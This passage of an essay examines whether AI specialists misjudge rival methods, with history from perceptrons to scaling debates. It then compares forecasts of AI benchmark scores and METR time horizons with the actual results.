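This is good evidence that a leading scientist's presence can keep other approaches out of a subfield, but weaker evidence that leading scientists misjudge those approaches, because Azoulay and colleagues measured papers and grants rather than opinions. The researchers found little sign that leading scientists had used their influence over funding or journals to keep outsiders out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader, and may have feared a hostile verdict that the leader would never have given. After a leader died, however, fewer outsiders entered the subfield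 if the leader's collaborators could limit access to grants or journals.

Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little evidence for Planck's stronger claim that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. They warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. That warning applies to much of today's AI research, because a few companies train the largest models.

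### Judging a method without practising it

The sociologist Harry Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" for the understanding of a field that people can gain by talking with its practitioners, without doing the work themselves. Collins is not a physicist, but he watched physicists make the first detection of gravitational waves. If he is right, specialists in one AI method can learn to judge another, but they have to spend time with the people who use it.

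In *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, Collins (2021) also distinguishes two kinds of criticism. Productive criticism tries to change practitioners' minds, so it has to start from an accurate account of their work. "Audience-directed" criticism tries to persuade outsiders, and it can succeed by misrepresenting its target. The gravitational-wave physicists spent five months looking for flaws in their own result before announcing it. Collins thought AI researchers did too little to find flaws in their own work, and that their companies' hype left outsiders to do it.

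Collins's own predictions have held up less well. He argued that AI was a long way from "repair", the human ability to work out from context what somebody means by a garbled or incomplete remark. He called the predictive text and spell-checkers of the time "clunky toys". He concluded from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's tests that GPT-3 understood language no better than earlier programs. Within a few years, chatbots routinely made sense of misspelt and half-finished questions.

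Collins had no rival AI method to defend, so loyalty to a method can't explain his mistake. He had also said what would change his mind. A machine would have to pass a version of the Turing test that required it to understand social context and repair broken speech, and he wrote that he would be "delighted" if one did.

### Perceptrons

The best-known story of specialists dismissing a rival method is about the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It learned to sort patterns into two classes. Each input *xᵢ*, such as one point in an image, has a weight *wᵢ*, and the perceptron answers "yes" if

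Σ *wᵢxᵢ* > *θ*,

where *θ* is a threshold. A learning rule adjusts the weights after each mistake. Rosenblatt claimed that if any set of weights would sort the examples correctly, the rule would find one. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not believe this at first, but Rosenblatt was right.

Rosenblatt and his backers also made much larger claims. In July 1958 the US Navy, which funded the project, held a press event at which a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view, and was correct 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions of the machine to walk, talk, reproduce themselves and be conscious. Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and, after one more difficult step, translate speech instantly. The perceptron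 shown at the event compared images by how much they overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles of similar size in random positions.

Minsky favoured the symbolic approach, in which programs manipulate explicit representations of knowledge. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Seymour Papert proved that Rosenblatt's machines could not compute some simple things. The easiest example is "exclusive or", where the answer should be "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. When both inputs are off, the sum is 0, so a correct "no" requires *θ* ≥ 0. When only one is on, a correct "yes" requires *w₁* > *θ* and *w₂* > *θ*. Together these imply *w₁* + *w₂* > 2*θ* ≥ *θ*. But when both inputs are on, a correct "no" requires *w₁* + *w₂* ≤ *θ*, which is a contradiction.

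Adding a layer to the perceptron solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and the output can turn on when only the first unit is active. In 1969, researchers had no good general way to train such layers. Minsky and Papert judged that extending the perceptron would probably be "sterile" as well, but this was a guess that their theorem did not support. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method of training networks with several layers that today's language models still depend on.

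Minsky wrote in 1968 that symbolic programs solved much harder problems than neural networks did, because they began with suitable methods and plenty of factual knowledge. He added that the field had agreed to set aside the problem of learning for the time being. His comparison therefore favoured problems that suited symbolic programs and left out learning, which perceptrons were meant to demonstrate. Newcomers to AI might hardly have heard of neural networks. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had excluded them from *Computers and Thought* (1963), the most important early collection of AI papers, because their progress was "barely discernible".

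Money also played a part. Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons*, and that he and Minsky had thought neural network research was wasting money and effort. Minsky recalled that perceptron researchers had wanted money for bigger machines although the work did not seem to be making progress. The main funder of American AI research, a Pentagon agency, favoured a few centres led by Minsky and other symbolic researchers.

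The theorem still holds, and Rosenblatt acknowledged limits to his machines. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how people came to believe that Minsky and Papert had shown the whole approach to be hopeless. Olazaran argues that this "official" version took hold because symbolic AI had gained institutions, resources and authority, and that people rewrote the history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert also distrusted the popular story, and compared it to a fairy tale in which he had a part. He made the comparison in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on Daily Papert, where he warned readers that he was not a neutral observer.

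### Expert systems

In the 1980s, symbolic researchers made the opposite mistake and overrated their own method. An expert system applies hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which its builders usually write after interviewing human specialists. MYCIN, one of the most famous, was a Stanford program that recommended treatments for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation in the medical journal JAMA, judges assessed recommendations from MYCIN and human doctors for ten cases of meningitis, without knowing which were which. They found 65% of the program's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford specialists, but doctors never used MYCIN routinely.

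In 1984 the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth forecast that AI would soon take over the work of doctors, lawyers, financial specialists and other professionals. The journalist who edited his article recounts the forecast and its aftermath in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*. Enthusiasm for AI collapsed soon after the forecast, and funding fell. When the journalist found him in 1998, Hayes-Roth admitted that AI had not lived up to expectations and explained that programs built for one specialised task were hard to adapt to others.

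Hayes-Roth knew expert systems about as well as anyone, and he had helped found Teknowledge, a company that sold them. He had worked on problems that suited the method, with a narrow scope and experts who could state their rules, and his standing depended on its success. These influences, which can make specialists underrate a rival method, also pushed him to overrate his own. In 2016, Hinton made a similar mistake about neural networks when he said that people should stop training radiologists.

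Some other AI researchers from the symbolic tradition were more cautious than Hayes-Roth. At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott and Roger Schank warned that inflated expectations could cause funding to collapse. Close knowledge of a method can therefore make people more sceptical of it as well as more enthusiastic.

### Computer vision before and after 2012

For years, most programs that recognised objects in photographs relied on features researchers had designed by hand, such as the directions of edges in each small patch of an image. A fairly simple classifier then learned which combinations of features indicated a dog or a chair. Neural-network researchers wanted their systems to learn the features as well. Yann LeCun's networks had read handwritten numbers on cheques in the 1990s, but many vision researchers doubted that the approach would work on ordinary photographs. Early in 2012,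 LeCun withdrew a paper from the main computer-vision conference after hostile reviews. He complained that it had always been hard to get papers on learned features accepted there.

That autumn, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet competition. Programs could make five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to. All five of the network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within two years, nearly all the leading entrants used neural networks.

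Earlier doubts about neural networks were reasonable, because the networks needed far more labelled images and computing power than researchers had in the 1990s. A vision researcher who said in 2005 that hand-designed features worked better on photographs was generally right at the time, but wrong to assume this would always be true.

Researchers at the competition's workshop also argued, reasonably, over whether the network's 2012 success at naming the main object in a photograph would carry over to the harder task of finding every object and marking where it is. Ross Girshick, Jeff Donahue, Trevor Darrell and Jitendra Malik, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on PASCAL VOC, an established benchmark for finding objects. They combined a similar network with a method for proposing regions of the image to examine. Their system scored 53.3% on the 2012 version of the benchmark,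 a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best.

Malik was a leading vision researcher long before neural networks dominated the field. He and his colleagues tested a doubt that many specialists shared, and published the result even though it favoured the newer method. The field's rapid change is hard to reconcile with Planck's idea that opponents have to die first. It fits better with the chess results, in which experts found the unfamiliar solution once the familiar one no longer worked.

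### Language researchers and scaling

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from cases like these in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods able to use ever more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on built-in human knowledge, in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He thought researchers kept forgetting this because building in knowledge helps in the short term and is more satisfying. His four examples are all successes, so they don't show how often the rule fails, and he did not count the general methods that had used a lot of computing power and achieved little.

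*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) measured how far researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies language technology, agreed with Sutton. The team ran the survey in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out, and analysed the answers of 327 active researchers. Only 17% agreed that larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, given the computing power and data that might exist this century. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts.

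The respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer. On average, they expected 47% to agree about scaling, nearly three times the actual figure. This was the largest error in the survey. But they underestimated support for linguistic structure and built-in assumptions. A researcher who doubted scaling in 2022 could easily have felt alone in that view, even though more than four-fifths of the respondents shared it. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were slightly less accurate than the others.

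The survey covered only about 5% of eligible researchers, with too many Americans and too few people from Asia. Even so, it gives a reason to be careful about accusing a whole field of bias, since even people in the field did not know what their colleagues believed.

Method doesn't explain all the disagreement. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% in Europe. Among women, 65% thought linguistic structure would be necessary, compared with 42% of men. These gaps may partly reflect the kinds of work that different groups do, but the published comparisons don't separate the effect of work from that of region or gender.

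Later chatbots translate, summarise and answer questions without anyone giving them a grammar, which is strong evidence against the view of respondents who expected to need explicit linguistic structure. But the survey's statement referred only to "some" important problems, so its supporters can keep their view as long as they can name one that remains unsolved. The statement about scaling is just as hard to settle, because companies have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models.

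### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun is awkward for the argument about method families. He helped to invent the neural networks that won in computer vision, and now he thinks that language models, which are also neural networks, will not lead to human-level AI. Besides his 2022 example of the pushed table, he has given a mathematical argument in talks since 2023. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is right is then

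(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right. For a 10,000-token answer, the chance is about one in 22,000.

The formula is correct under these assumptions, but models now fit them less well. Reasoning models can notice and correct their mistakes. Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in attempts that could use up to 100 million tokens. The formula would predict almost certain failure over even a small part of that length unless errors were extraordinarily rare. LeCun may still be right that language models lack something important, but this argument now gives his view little support.

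The world models that LeCun favours would predict an abstract description of what happens next, instead of every word or pixel. He left Meta to start AMI Labs, a company based on this approach, so he has money and reputation at stake, as do the companies that sell language models.

Supporters and critics of language models can cite the same principle. Supporters often quoted Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*. But in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that these models were the right path, because they learn to imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He has spent his career on reinforcement learning, where systems learn from such results. His doubt could reflect a specialist's bias or an understanding of what language models lack, and his career alone can't show which.

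### What the sceptical majority would have to explain

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

In the survey that Højer and colleagues ran a few months earlier, about 60% of respondents doubted that future systems based on technology similar to current language models would be intelligent. Of the senior researchers, 77% denied that current systems were intelligent, while about 56% of students thought they were. Computational linguists were especially sceptical, at about 86%. Many of them had worked on explicit models of language that the new systems made less useful.

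These patterns fit the argument about method families, but they have other explanations. Senior researchers have lived through more hype, and linguists may require more of a system before calling it intelligent. People who described their field as "AI" were also more sceptical than average, at about 73%.

Sceptics in the AAAI survey now have to explain AI's rapid progress. The best systems used to fail nearly all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and now solve nearly all of them. Agents succeed on far more of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects than before, and AI has proved theorems that surprised mathematicians. Any respondent who expected current approaches to stall soon after the survey was wrong.

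But the question was about artificial general intelligence, and respondents can point out that no model met the employee standard on any of Epoch AI's tasks in November 2026. They can also say that the progress came from new ideas rather than scale, but they need to say which ideas. Reasoning models, reinforcement learning on checkable problems and the use of tools all existed before March 2025. If those count as "current approaches", most of the obvious explanations for the progress are approaches that respondents doubted. Respondents should be able to name any decisive idea that came later. Companies publish too little about how they train their best models for outsiders to settle the matter.

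### Telling bias from sound doubt

The famous cases make specialists look worse than they are, because people remember the sceptics who were wrong better than those who correctly dismissed a method that nobody uses any more. If specialists dismiss 20 new methods and one succeeds, they were right 95% of the time, but the histories will mostly be about the exception. Minsky and Papert's guess about larger networks is famous because neural networks came back. Estimating specialists' accuracy would require a list of methods drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed, and none of the evidence above includes one.

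Supporters of a rival method are biased too. Rosenblatt promised far more than his machine could do, and Hayes-Roth's prediction failed within a few years. If the public had discounted only the sceptics, it would have been left with the 1958 press reports. A fair rule is to give less weight to people who say what their careers would lead us to expect, and more to people who speak against their own interest. By that rule, the Berkeley group's result deserved more weight than praise from people who had always worked on neural networks.

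An expert's doubt is also easier to judge when it is specific. Minsky and Papert proved exactly which machines can't do which tasks, so anyone can check their theorem without considering why they wrote it. They gave no such conditions for their remark about sterile extensions. LeCun's formula is more useful than a general complaint about language models because it predicts that errors will multiply as answers get longer, which people can test.

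Forecasts would provide a more direct test of bias. Researchers could ask specialists in two method families to predict how systems from both families will score on the same tasks. Suppose both systems then score 50%. If each group had predicted 60% for its own method and 30% for the other, loyalty would be a good explanation for the errors. If both groups had predicted 30% for the same system, they would share a mistake that loyalty can't explain, such as relying on old results.

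The surveys of AI researchers mostly asked for opinions about intelligence or the distant future, which are hard to mark right or wrong. Michael and colleagues' 2022 survey included one prediction that can be checked in 2030. Of their respondents, 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would clearly draw on the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. They also recorded each person's subfield, so they could then check whether the researchers closest to linguistics were the most mistaken.

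## Forecasts of test scores compared with outcomes

Benchmark scores are among the few things about AI's future that people can forecast precisely and check soon afterwards. Since 2021, contests and surveys have collected these forecasts from superforecasters, AI specialists and interested amateurs. Most of the forecasts were too low, some far too low, but respondents to one large survey for 2025 came close on most benchmarks.

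### The first contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks. The forecasts came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams.

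The forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it rose to 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely to contain them. Their forecasts for the two computer vision benchmarks were much closer. They predicted 73.0% on a test of recognising what happens in videos, and the result was 75.3%. On a test of classifying deliberately altered images, they predicted 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%.

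The error on MATH depended heavily on timing. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model whose results appeared on 30 June, the day the contest ended. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the contest had ended a day earlier.

Weak incentives may have contributed to the Hypermind forecasters' errors, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's interface also limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and it too thought such fast progress unlikely. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022.

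Some forecasters adjusted quickly. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reviewed the predictions for June 2023, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best, and Steinhardt's own forecasts were almost as good. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Their median forecast in the summer of 2022 was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt had estimated would already be possible by combining the strengths of two existing models.

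Steinhardt had thought that AI experts were even worse than Hypermind's forecasters at predicting test scores, but he based this on hallway conversations. When experts submitted numerical forecasts in a formal tournament, they did better than generalists. An expert's casual remark about what AI can't do may therefore be a poor guide to what the same expert would predict after some thought.

One participant replied to Steinhardt that he did not answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Forecasters without such access had to predict a result that a company already had.

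Forecasters erred in both directions on a larger set of questions. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias in Metaculus's forecasts because opposite errors cancelled out. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that all the measures other than benchmarks had much to do with AI, since the world's top supercomputers, for example, mostly run scientific simulations.

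### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants forecast events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. On the AI questions, the domain experts were AI specialists.

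By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI's results on MATH, on MMLU, on QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the outcomes:

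| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH had been lower still. They were 95% sure that the 2024 score would be below 55%, and Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, which reached 50% around the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but these were still too low.

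A common score for a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and everyone else scores less than 0. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters score ln 0.023 = −3.77 and the domain experts score ln 0.086 = −2.45. Someone who had given gold a 50% chance would score −0.69.

The superforecasters scored 1.32 points lower than the experts. If AI had not won gold, they would have scored −0.02 and the experts −0.09, a lead of only 0.07. They would need about 20 similar questions on which the event did not happen to make up for this one. The superforecasters' 2.3% may still have been a reasonable forecast, because a single Olympiad can't show how often events of this kind happen. If they happen less often than about one time in 21, a forecaster who always says 2.3% will score better in the long run than one who always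 says 8.6%.

Language models got better at all four tasks for many of the same reasons, including larger models and better training, so the four outcomes don't count as four separate forecasting failures. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' would imply about 1 in 500. But suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress in language models a 10% chance, and expects all four results if it happens and none if it doesn't. The chance of all four results is then 10%, the same as the chance of each one. If all four happen, the forecaster has made one mistake that affects four forecasts.

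The real case lies between these extremes. All four outcomes together can't be more likely than the least likely one, so the superforecasters' forecasts implied a chance of at most 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is still a bad miss, but the implied chance was not necessarily as low as 1 in 32,000.

The experts may have forecast AI more accurately because they expected rapid progress in their own field, rather than because they knew more about AI. They also expected more change than the superforecasters did in green technology, and that made their forecasts less accurate. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the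 experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

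The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. It would have been useless for forecasting MATH or MMLU scores. For AI benchmarks, the trend line is a more relevant baseline, at least once a benchmark has enough past scores to show a trend.

### Thresholds that AI crossed early

*What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes from up to three years later. Other forecasts went out of date much faster.

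In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of specialists on a demanding professional test. The median respondent expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

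The researchers compared AI with the human teams only after collecting the forecasts, so respondents could not look up how close AI already was. Much of the respondents' error probably came from misjudging how good AI was at the time rather than how fast it was improving. Someone who thinks a model is far below a threshold when it is just below it will forecast a date that is years too late, even if they know exactly how fast AI is improving.

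The LEAP panel made a similar error about programming. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

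However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's article pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they missed by three. With so few problems, luck matters a lot. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in six. The best score by any model settles the question, so each new model adds another chance that a lucky run will decide it.

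LEAP also asked when AI would beat the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI forecasters with a baseline that superforecasters set in 2024. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. By July, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity falls short of beating the baseline, but it came early enough to make the later dates look doubtful.

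The superforecasters had not necessarily been optimistic about AI's judgement. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to a summary that called them "the most bullish group". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their reputation, but it quoted the reasons they had given. They said that many of the questions concerned weather, sport and financial data, where AI has an advantage in handling information, and that new systems took the test every two weeks, so one would eventually pass by chance. Some of those who named an early date also thought that passing would not mean much. Forecasts of a score depend partly on how forecasters think the test works, so people who think poorly of a test may expect AI to pass it sooner.

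### The survey that came close

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey around the end of 2024 that asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited most of its 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their views were therefore very different from those of the XPT's superforecasters and most AI researchers.

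Respondents forecast scores on five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple work on a computer. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

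| Benchmark | Best score at the time | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, and the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, which widened the error. Although these respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone, their forecasts were too low on four of the five benchmarks, but only trivially so on two of those.

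They probably succeeded partly because they were forecasting only a year ahead. Over three years, small errors about the rate of progress add up, and new training methods can appear. But a short horizon can't fully explain their success, because Hypermind's forecasters missed the 2022 MATH score by almost 38 points over ten months, and Prieto found no relation between how far ahead a Metaculus question looked and how accurate the forecast was.

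Trends help to explain the rest. When Hypermind's forecasters predicted MATH scores in 2021, the benchmark was new and hardly any models had attempted it. By the end of 2024, people had seen scores on many benchmarks rise from low to high and could expect the same again. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and suggested two reasons why the Cybench forecasts were wrong. Some respondents had called the benchmark hard and had not extended the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since these might suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks.

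The survey's timing also helped the respondents. While it was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* divides 413 of the respondents into 138 who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after. The later group, two-thirds of the 413, therefore had to predict a rise from 24% to about 40%, which is much easier than predicting one from 2%.

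Finally, the respondents chose to take part, so they may have been mostly people who follow AI closely and expect it to advance quickly. Such people will do well in a year when it does. Their near miss in 2025 doesn't show how they would have done in a year of slow progress, when their forecasts might have been far too high. However, their long-term expectations don't seem to explain their accuracy, since respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner. Knowing the latest scores and trends may have mattered more, and so may taking the median of more than 400 answers.

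The survey's respondents were less accurate on some other questions. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Respondents also misjudged AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI.

### Forecasts of how long a task AI can finish

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, soon thought that her next forecast was too low. It used the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. METR has models attempt software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to do it. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

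P(success) = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three.

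METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it completes. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who are slower than those who know it well. Like most benchmark questions, the tasks are tidier than ordinary work.

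On 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Extrapolating the trend since 2019, slightly less than two doublings a year, gave a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because progress seemed to have sped up. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who was working at METR by early March, wrote that month in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

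Twelve hours is still less than 24, so Cotra's forecast had not yet failed when she changed her mind. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was extremely uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the results of individual tasks than on this estimate. Of the 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and four of those reliably.

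LEAP's panellists were more cautious. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, they predicted the longest that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported. This was already above the public's median and only about 18 minutes below the experts'. METR had tested an early version of the model, so the version Anthropic's partners were using may already have exceeded the experts' median.

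The panel's longer forecasts look low too. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. At the long-run rate Cotra used, that would take nine or ten months from May 2026, until early 2027. The experts' date makes sense only if they expected progress to slow sharply or didn't work out what the trend implied.

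By the time METR published the Mythos figure, it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it reported results on a new set that included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

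### How solid the measurements are

A forecast can miss because the forecaster misjudged AI or because the measurement was poor. METR's time horizon is the most closely examined case. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that modelling choices affect the estimates more as models come close to solving all the tasks.

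The horizons are less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But systematic error in these human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. A forecast that AI's horizon will double in a given period is therefore better supported than a forecast that it will reach 24 hours by December.

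Equal steps on the scale are not equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks of about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who extended the trend from when AI was improving within that easier range could overestimate later progress.

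Test set-ups also change between the forecast and the result, so people who agree about what a model can do may still score the same forecast differently. Soon after the June 2023 deadline in Steinhardt's contest, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH, far above the official 69.6%. Readers disagreed about whether such a result should count. One argued that a program can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which does not test problem-solving. Another saw no reason to forbid a tool that the model can use.

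Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for this kind of break in the public record. Seven systems had results on both the original and the revised version of METR's tasks. When one model's horizon was double another's on the original version, it was on average about 2.3 times as long on the revised version. Forecasters therefore can't directly check a prediction made on the original scale against a result on the revised one. Seven systems are too few to estimate this relationship precisely, but Costa's wider finding does not depend on it. Of the 71 quantitative results in his sample, 52 came from METR's revised time-horizon programme. An error in METR's methods could therefore affect most of the evidence at once, much as one advance in language models affected all four AI questions in the XPT.

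### How organisers choose and word questions

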